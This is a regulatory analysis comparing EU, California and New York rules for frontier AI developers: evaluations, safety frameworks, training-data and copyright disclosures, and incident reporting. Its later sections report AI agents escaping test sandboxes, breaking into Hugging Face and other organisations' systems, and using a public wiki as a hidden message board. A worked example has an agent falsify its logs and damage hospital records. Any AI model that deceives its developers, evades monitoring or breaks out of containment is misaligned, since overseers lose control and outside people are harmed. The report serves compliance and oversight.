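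Cooperation between Britain and the United States shows that public bodies in different countries can agree on a test set-up, though it doesn't prove that the AI Office would accept the same evidence. The joint assessment also includes the kind of caveats the Code requires. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalties for noisy behaviour and a route deliberately built in for the attacker, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-defended hospital.

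CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, but its joint assessment with UK AISI about two weeks later gave the model 24%. UK AISI and CAISI don't explain the difference, which could come from a change in the set-up or from chance. If CAISI's figures for one model can differ this much, a provider should expect its own score to differ from the government's and keep the records needed to find out why.

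### What a system card could contribute

Companies publish many of their results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic reports five of its own cyber evaluations in its 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, along with further tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Evidence in the Opus 5 card | Use in the EU file | Use for US agencies |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Cyber offence | Strong, because CAISI uses the same benchmark |
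| OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym | Cyber offence | Possible; CAISI's July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't use them |
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber range tests | Cyber offence, possibly as external evaluation | Good, because CAISI has worked with the institute on such tests |
| Assessment of chemical and biological risk | CBRN | Outside the order's published scope, but relevant to CAISI |

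ExploitBench offers the clearest overlap, but the card would need to link each test to a risk scenario before it could serve as a Model Report. A browser benchmark is good evidence for a scenario in which attackers take over people's computers through malicious websites, while the cyber range is more useful for assessing an attack on a hospital network.

The card's comparisons between models could also save work in Europe. Anthropic found Opus 5 better than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks but weaker than Mythos 5, especially at exploiting the flaws it found. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it permits some work on source-code vulnerabilities. If Fable 5 has been through the Code's full assessment, Anthropic could argue that Opus 5 is "similarly safe or safer" for cyber offence and needs no new external evaluation. It would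 first have to show that the looser safeguard doesn't materially increase the risk.

### What public benchmarks leave out

A provider can't complete its European file with the general benchmarks that companies usually quote. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how well these benchmarks match the capabilities and tendencies that the Code associates with systemic risk.

The researchers reviewed the public documentation of five leading developers and selected six sets of questions, with 194,955 questions in total. Five sets were in common use, including MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, and BBQ, a test of social bias. The sixth was Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers compared three language models' labels with theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched the experts' most closely,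 with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then used that model to classify all the questions.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to state falsehoods and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Some questions counted for both. Only 31 questions in the collection dealt with offensive cyber capabilities and 17 with CBRN weapons. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research.

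When Prandi and colleagues grouped the questions by the Code's four risks, 88.2% covered harmful manipulation, 1.7% CBRN, 0.8% cyber offence and 0.4% loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading because most of it comes from factual questions, where the study treats a wrong answer as a sign of hallucination and hallucination as a component of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive people.

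The choice of benchmarks also explains much of the gap. The researchers left out coding tests and SecureBio's biology tests, although they list OpenAI and Anthropic as users of the biology tests. The study therefore shows, as the researchers conclude, that general benchmarks can't satisfy the Code on their own, but not that companies had no tests for dangerous capabilities in 2025.

Newer tests have narrowed the gap for some risks. DualChem has 600 questions, all on chemistry, and ExploitBench requires models to build working attacks instead of answering questions about them. Evidence about loss of control still depends more on company research and specialist evaluators. Anthropic concluded that Claude Fable 5.1 was well below its human researchers at AI research, and tests by METR, an independent evaluation group, were consistent with that. Yet Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic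 risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Those evaluations therefore provided evidence about control as well as hacking ability.

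## Safety frameworks, model reports and public disclosures

California and New York ask AI developers to explain their safety practices publicly, while the EU asks for most of the detail in confidential files for the AI Office. A provider can publish one framework that meets California's requirements and serves as the public summary under the Code of Practice. It must prepare the rest of the EU file separately, including documents on training data and copyright, which the published order on federal reviews doesn't mention.

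### The documents side by side

| Document | Who receives it | Public? | Due | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Safety and Security Framework | AI Office | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Before release | Check at least every 12 months |
| EU: Model Report | AI Office | Summary, on the same condition | By release | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions; sooner if risks change |
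| EU: technical documentation | AI Office, on request; parts go to downstream providers | No | By release | When the information changes |
| EU: training-content summary | Everyone | Yes | By release | Every six months if the provider trains on new data; sooner for major changes |
| EU: copyright policy | No automatic recipient | Summary encouraged | By release | Provider keeps it current |
| California: frontier AI framework | Everyone | Yes | In force since January 2026 | Yearly review; material changes public within 30 days |
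| California: transparency report | Everyone | Yes | By release | For each substantially modified model |
| California: summary of risks from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | With each new summary |

The Framework and the Model Report come from the Code, so they bind only signatories with a model in the systemic-risk class. The other three EU documents come from the AI Act.

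### What the European files contain

Besides the risk tiers and their safeguards, the Framework must explain when the company runs lighter tests during development and who is responsible for what. The Code, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. For example, the company might estimate a 50% chance of this within nine months. Competitors would value such a forecast, but the AI Office must keep it confidential.

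At least once a year after release, the company must check whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. It must record any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them. A serious incident can make the check due sooner.

Much of the Model Report consists of test results, but the provider must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the remaining risk would no longer hold. For a model with strong hacking skills, one such condition might be attackers learning to bypass the filter that blocks requests for exploit code. The report also contains the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message) and a general description of how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months. A provider that has found a much cheaper way to train models may have to describe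 it too, because it could change the risks from AI more widely.

The European Commission's Code requires signatories to submit the Model Report unredacted, except where national security laws that bind them require redactions. This exception removes most of the apparent conflict between American secrecy law and the duty to report all relevant test results. A provider may redact a classified American result without breaking the Code, though the AI Office then has less evidence to judge the model. The Code has no such exception for the Framework.

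A provider must update the Model Report when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, for example because it has given the model new tools or because a similar model has caused a serious incident. The most capable models also need an update every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or the provider will release a more capable one within a month. At the pace of releases in 2026, a new model will often need its own report before the six months are up.

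Annex XI of the AI Act lists the contents of the technical documentation, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods and data, compute, and known or estimated energy consumption. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces a form from the Code that providers can use for this documentation. The AI Office sees only the items it requests, and must state the legal basis and purpose of each request. Providers must keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. Waiting for a request before completing the form is risky, since the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

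### What the American documents contain

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and responds to safety incidents. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law sets few minimum standards. The commitments in the framework are still legally binding, as METR explains in its guide to frontier AI laws, and a violation can cost up to $1 million.

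A company that promises outside testing for every model breaks the law if it skips one test. This gives developers a reason to promise less, such as outside testing only "where appropriate", which leaves them much more room. The Code also leaves companies a lot of discretion, but it sets minimum requirements that a weakly worded framework can't remove.

"Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 is also narrower than systemic risk in the EU. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with CBRN weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that helped manipulate an election wouldn't normally meet this definition,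 however serious the result.

The transparency report for each new model gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. SB 53 lets a developer put all this in a system card, so a company that already publishes detailed cards has little to add.

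A company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it. California requires a summary of the developer's assessments of risks from internal use during that time. The EU has no close equivalent. The Code calls for providers to describe internal use in the Model Report, but a model that stays in-house may never need one.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require the same two public documents, a framework and a transparency report. Large developers must also file an ownership statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A developer that already complies with SB 53 should need to change little in its framework.

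The published order on federal reviews doesn't prescribe any documents, and public accounts mention little beyond lists of possible early users and, according to Axios, logs of employee access.

### OpenAI's framework, clause by clause

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California and the EU on 28 May 2026. The document is the company's complete framework under SB 53, but under the Code it is only the public summary of a longer Safety and Security Framework.

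Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes several of its provisions, which the table below sets against the two sets of rules.

| OpenAI's framework | What SB 53 asks for | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Covers cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control | Catastrophic risks, which don't include manipulation as such | A structured search for other systemic risks |
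| Describes how OpenAI assesses and reduces these risks | Thresholds and safeguards | Measurable tiers, forecasts and reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Uses outside experts and independent evaluators | An account of how the developer uses third parties | Independent evaluation of each systemic risk, with exceptions |
| Addresses cybersecurity protection | Protection of unreleased weights | Defences against specified kinds of attackers |
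| Sets up an incident response plan | How the developer identifies and responds to incidents | Reports to the AI Office |
| Provides for Model Reports | A public transparency report | A full report for the AI Office |
| Names executives who can propose changes | What triggers an update | A changelog and a yearly check on whether the company followed its Framework |
| Puts OpenAI Ireland in charge of EU compliance and OpenAI OpCo in charge of California | Internal governance practices | Four defined responsibilities at different levels of the company |

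The list of risks follows the Code more closely than it follows SB 53. OpenAI could have left out harmful manipulation if it had written the document only for California.

The Code also sets a minimum standard for security, which SB 53 does not. The company must defend its model weights against insiders and against outside attackers roughly comparable to a team of ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. A model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

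OpenAI may commit to slightly less than the Code requires on updating model reports. In Blockport's summary, OpenAI commits to reassess at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. The Code requires an updated report at that point unless an exception applies. The summary may be a loose paraphrase, but the difference would matter to a provider copying OpenAI's text.

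The requirements on responsibility need the most interpretation. A signatory must assign people to oversee how it handles systemic risk, manage the risks, support and monitor that work, and independently check that it is adequate. The easiest way to show compliance includes giving the monitoring job to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for these parts of the Code's rules on responsibility because they most need clarifying.

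The September accord, titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, might reduce the work of complying with EU rules. A company could assign the Code's oversight role to the board committee it promised in the accord. It could also use the accord's external audits as part of its independent checks, provided they cover systemic risks in enough depth.

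Another provider could write one document for both regimes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives sample text for a hypothetical developer. METR based it mainly on the Code and later added SB 53 as a source. The American document is mostly a shorter version of the European one, so it is easier to write the European version first and cut it down.

OpenAI keeps its older Preparedness Framework separate. OpenAI (2026) calls that framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic similarly published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. This separation may help the companies legally, because a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may be harder for California to enforce as part of the binding framework. Customers and regulators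 therefore need to check which document contains a particular safety promise.

### Training data

Even open-source models need a public summary of their training content. The European Commission's template is mandatory and has three parts:

- General information about the provider, the model and the types and amounts of training data.
- Data sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data.
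- Data processing, including how the provider respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content.

For scraped data, providers must name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), say when the crawlers collected the data and list the top 10% of domains scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers must also say whether they trained on data from users of their products, but they don't have to disclose the personal information itself.

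The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, tracks these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December 2026, it had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models whose summaries it couldn't find. The Lab calls that list preliminary, and some entries may not be violations, since one summary can cover several models if its content would be identical for each.

The Lab grades summaries for transparency and usefulness. Two small models from the French company Pleias got A+ for both. GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+.

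The Lab explained the low grades in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). As of August, no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template calls for this. Most said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version. A newspaper still couldn't find out whether its articles were in the training data. Some statements were too vague to check, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content. The AI Office is now investigating the summaries, according to a Euractiv report that the Lab cites.

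California has a partial equivalent in a separate law, AB 2013. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted material and when the developer collected it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries under this law. A provider can use the same internal records for both jurisdictions, but it must still fill in the EU template, where the biggest addition is the list of domains.

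### Copyright

EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. The AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Under recital 106, they should do so wherever they train their models, including in the United States.

The Code's copyright chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires signatories to describe their copyright policy in a single document. They may not bypass paywalls, and must keep their crawlers off sites that courts or public authorities in the EU recognise as persistent commercial infringers. The crawlers must also obey robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website they should not visit. Signatories must take proportionate technical steps to stop models from unlawfully reproducing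 protected training content, and give rightsholders a way to complain.

A provider has to meet many of these requirements long before release. If it ignored robots.txt when crawling for training data, it can't fix that with a better policy just before launch. A company that collects data with only American law in mind may therefore find out too late that its model causes legal problems in Europe.

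Signatories can keep the policy itself private. According to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, earlier drafts of the Code required public transparency about the policy, but the third draft only encouraged signatories to publish a summary. The final version kept that approach. Signatories must still publish information about their crawlers and how these handle rights reservations, so website owners can at least find out how to block them.

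In the US, SB 53, RAISE and the published executive order contain no similar requirement. US copyright law still applies to AI companies, but courts decide disputes over training case by case, often by asking whether the copying was fair use. AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose whether its datasets contain copyrighted works, but not to have a policy for respecting reservations.

### What signing the Code gives a provider

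Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the AI Act, and the Code states that even adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The main benefit of signing is that the company knows in advance what the European Commission will check, because the Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties that chapter covers.

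Article 101 of the Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories also take part in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which works on applying the Code consistently. This gives them an early chance to influence how the Office interprets vague terms such as "appropriate".

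The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that doesn't sign the Code compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. They also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access. For example, if a non-signatory used only its own testers for cyber risks, it would need to show that their work was as reliable as an independent evaluation.

A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice gains some flexibility. The Act requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't mention a Model Report, so the company can choose its own format and isn't bound by the Code's six-month schedule. How useful this flexibility is depends on whether the AI Office accepts the company's approach.

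### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, without explaining the drop. The 21 include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies have to follow the safety chapter. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk models. Several signatories are small or specialised companies that probably need to follow only the transparency and copyright chapters.

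xAI signed only the safety chapter. It must therefore find other ways to show that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, including the technical documentation. Opting out doesn't affect the public summary of training content, because the Act itself makes that compulsory. xAI's summary for Grok 4.5 got a C for both transparency and usefulness from the AI Accountability Lab.

Meta declined to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. It has published training summaries for several of its models, including Muse Spark, whose summary got the same grades as the one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At least for these summaries, signing hasn't made an obvious difference to quality.

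Meta already has a safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists alongside those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Meta could use that framework, or a later version, as the basis for the comparison the guidelines suggest.

No Chinese company was on the Code's signatory list, though the AI Accountability Lab has found training summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent. Bertuzzi reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

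### Whether the EU only wrote down existing practice

AI companies often present the European rules as close to what they were doing anyway. Anthropic said it had long championed the Code's values when it announced that it would sign. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) refers to the company's "longstanding commitment" to responsible AI, but also says the company has strengthened its approach in line with the EU framework, which implies that the rules did change something.

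The companies have a good case on the subjects the safety chapter covers. Some began publishing safety policies in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with companies' public documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

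A relevant passage can still commit a company to much less than the Code requires. For example, a company might say that it "works with external experts", while the Code sets conditions for those experts' independence, time and access to the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, and even the best framework earned well under half of the available points. The low scores suggest that the frameworks left out a lot. They don't show that a company would breach the Code, because the criteria come from risk management in other safety-critical industries and are stricter than the Code in places.

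Harmful manipulation is the clearest example of the EU asking for something new from a company with an established safety framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and handled it through usage rules instead. Three months later, the Code required signatories to always assess manipulation. Manipulation now appears in OpenAI's governance framework, probably because of the Code.

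This example also shows why newer frameworks are poor evidence for the companies' claim. Since 2025, companies have been writing them with the Code and SB 53 in mind, so a close match with those rules may mean only that they adapted to them.

Critics worry that the Code follows industry practice too closely. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that giving providers extensive discretion and involving industry in standard-setting could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This concern applies most to the risk tiers, which companies define themselves, and less to the Model Report, because the AI Office sees reasoning and test samples that a company might leave out of a public system card.

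The companies' claim is weakest on training data. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not explain in its technical report how it had built the training dataset, citing competition and safety. Three years later, leading companies publish summaries of their training data, but they omit lists of domains, which suggests they still consider some of this information too sensitive or risky to disclose.

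## Incident reports and regulators' questions

The EU requires reports on more kinds of incident than California or New York does, and it asks for more detail. The US voluntary framework isn't publicly known to require any incident reports. A provider can use one investigation for all its reports, but it has to explain separately why the incident qualifies under each law. In summer 2026, AI agents broke out of company tests and into other organisations' systems, which raised the question whether the EU's reporting duty covers unreleased models.

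### What counts as an incident

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
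- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

That definition is written for AI systems. The Code of Practice applies the same categories to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, the theft of model weights, and a model copying its own weights out of the company.

Signatories must report an incident if they reasonably suspect that their model was responsible, even without proof, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) points out. They must also look for incidents themselves rather than wait for victims to contact them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists media reports, research papers and incident databases among the sources they must monitor. Signatories must also give users and downstream companies a clear way to report problems.

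California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

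The last category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's definition.

These differences matter most for cyberattacks in which nobody is hurt. If criminals used a model to steal a bank's customer records, a signatory would probably have to tell the AI Office, but neither state would normally require a report. Conversely, a developer might have to report to California that a model had secretly disabled its monitoring, even before the model had harmed anyone. In the EU, the same discovery might only require the provider to update its Model Report.

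### The deadlines

| Rules | Event | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days | AI Office |
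| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority |
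| US voluntary framework | None publicly known | – | – |

The Code's deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. California's run from the discovery of the incident, and Governor Hochul's office described New York's 72 hours as running from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. A company that takes a week to decide whether a strange log entry was an incident may therefore have different deadlines from one that decides in an hour, so companies should record who knew what and when.

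After the first EU report, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It must keep the documentation for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. California lets a developer amend its report when it learns more but sets no schedule for amendments.

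For providers that haven't signed the Code, the only deadline is the Act's "without undue delay". If they report later than a signatory would, they might have to justify the delay.

The published text of Executive Order 14409 doesn't require incident reports, and the public accounts of the US voluntary framework don't mention any. The seven unpublished pages could require them. Some companies have made their own promises to the government. In June, for example, Anthropic promised to warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks.

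### One incident, several deadlines

Suppose that in March 2027 the provider from the earlier sections is using its flagship model as an agent to test the company's own software. The model is already on sale in the EU, California and New York, and the provider has signed the Code.

At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March, engineers discover that the agent falsified its logs, left its isolated test environment, broke into a Munich hospital's network and copied files. Nobody has been hurt. The provider concludes that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which makes this a critical safety incident in both states. It is also a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code.

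At 9 a.m. the next day, the hospital reports that the agent also damaged its medication records. Patients could get the wrong doses, so there is now an imminent risk of death.

| Deadline | Report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 March, 9 a.m. | Warning to an appropriate authority | SB 53 and RAISE: 24 hours after the provider learned of the danger to patients |
| Saturday 6 March, 9 a.m. | Report to New York | RAISE: 72 hours after the discovery |
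| Saturday 6 March | First report to the AI Office, if the disruption is serious and irreversible | Code: 2 days after the provider learned of the disruption |
| Monday 8 March | First report to the AI Office otherwise | Code: 5 days after the discovery of the breach |
| Thursday 18 March | Report to California | SB 53: 15 days after the discovery |
| Friday 2 April | Update to the AI Office | Code: 4 weeks after the first report, if the provider sent it on 5 March |
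| Monday 14 June | Final report to the AI Office | Code: 60 days after the provider resolves the incident on 15 April |

The provider would be wise to send the first EU report on Friday 5 March. Under the Code, the deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider knew this on Wednesday, so the AI Office might not accept that the two days began when the hospital called. It may also take weeks to find out whether the damage is irreversible. An early report does no harm even if the hospital restores its records from a backup, in which case the five-day deadline probably applied.

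The 24-hour warning is the most urgent, and the statutes let the developer choose who receives it. For patients in Munich, the German police or health authorities could act sooner than an agency in Sacramento. The provider should also warn the hospital directly, whatever the reporting rules require.

The provider can reuse much of the first EU report in the American ones. California requires the date, a short plain account of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The provider can copy the date and the account from the EU report, which would already mention that the agent was testing the company's own software. The provider needs to rewrite the reasons, because the EU report is about a break-in and damage to a hospital, while the state reports depend on the agent's deception of its developer.

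The Code requires much more than California does. A signatory must describe the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. It must also analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and recommend what authorities should do. California's report is therefore mostly a subset of the European one, and it is due later. A provider that writes the European report first has little left to do for either state.

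Companies may hesitate to put early suspicions in writing. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission can still investigate what it learns, and the root-cause analysis would be an obvious place to start.

### The summer 2026 incidents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to the police but didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent had been running on its models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face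 breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

At the end of July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models. More cases became public in September, including an earlier attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

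OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euronext reported that Commission officials told reporters both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before these became public. The dates when OpenAI learned that its models were involved and when it told the Commission aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether it met the Code's five-day deadline. The Commission's enforcement powers hadn't begun, so it couldn't have fined OpenAI at that point.

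The timing of a later report is more awkward for OpenAI. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived. The Next Web, which Cornelißen cites, reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it.

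If the wiki episode was a serious cybersecurity breach, waiting several weeks to report it would have broken the Code's deadline. But OpenAI may have reported it long before September, and using a public wiki to exchange messages might not qualify as a serious breach. A company can also report an incident voluntarily when it isn't sure it has to.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information". More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to Borak.

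Cornelißen reports that Regnier described one subject of the requests as safety and security and the other as copyright and transparency. The figure of more than 30 companies seems to come mainly from the copyright part. Euractiv reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These were developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions.

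The safety questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models, both digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

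Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. These questions presumably belong to the safety part. He also found the requests more demanding than their title suggested.

It's less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) names both, along with Google. But the Commission hasn't published a list, and Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them for months. Since the Commission was already discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, it may not have needed to send either company a formal request in August.

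Companies must answer the Commission's formal requests. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company if it still doesn't answer, according to Euractiv. A false answer can also bring a fine, so a provider should check that its answers agree with its Model Report, its incident reports and what it has told American officials.

The Commission also created ways for others to report problems. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for downstream providers. Through these, the AI Office could learn of an incident from an employee or a customer before the provider's deadline.

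The pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic grew in the autumn. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the Commission's power to recall a model in extreme cases. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, according to a report by Maximilian Henning summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

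A provider that can't follow what its agents are doing may discover an incident late or never, and the reporting deadlines don't begin until it knows its model was involved. Critics already think the EU relies too heavily on what companies tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, called on the EU to build its own capacity to check providers' claims, including claims about computing power and test results.

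### Whether the Act covers an unreleased model

By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the cases raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

The argument that the Act does not cover the break-in rests on two provisions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point from the definition of a general-purpose model. For this reason, Küsters, of the think tank cep, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Huxiu calls the exclusion a structural gap, because the Act's drafters had finished products in mind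 and the models that got out of control were still being tested.

Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but it appears not to cover an agent that breaks into a real company. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This suggests a trial the provider planned, and nobody at OpenAI planned to test its models on Hugging Face.

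The case for coverage starts with Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. Signatories to the Code promise to assess risks, protect the model and report serious incidents throughout that lifecycle.

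The duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model during training shows that the exclusion isn't absolute. Opponents of coverage can reply that the legislators expressly made the notification duty start before release but didn't do the same for incident reports. The Code is voluntary, so it can't by itself create a duty to report incidents before release.

The answer is likely to depend on which model caused the incident.

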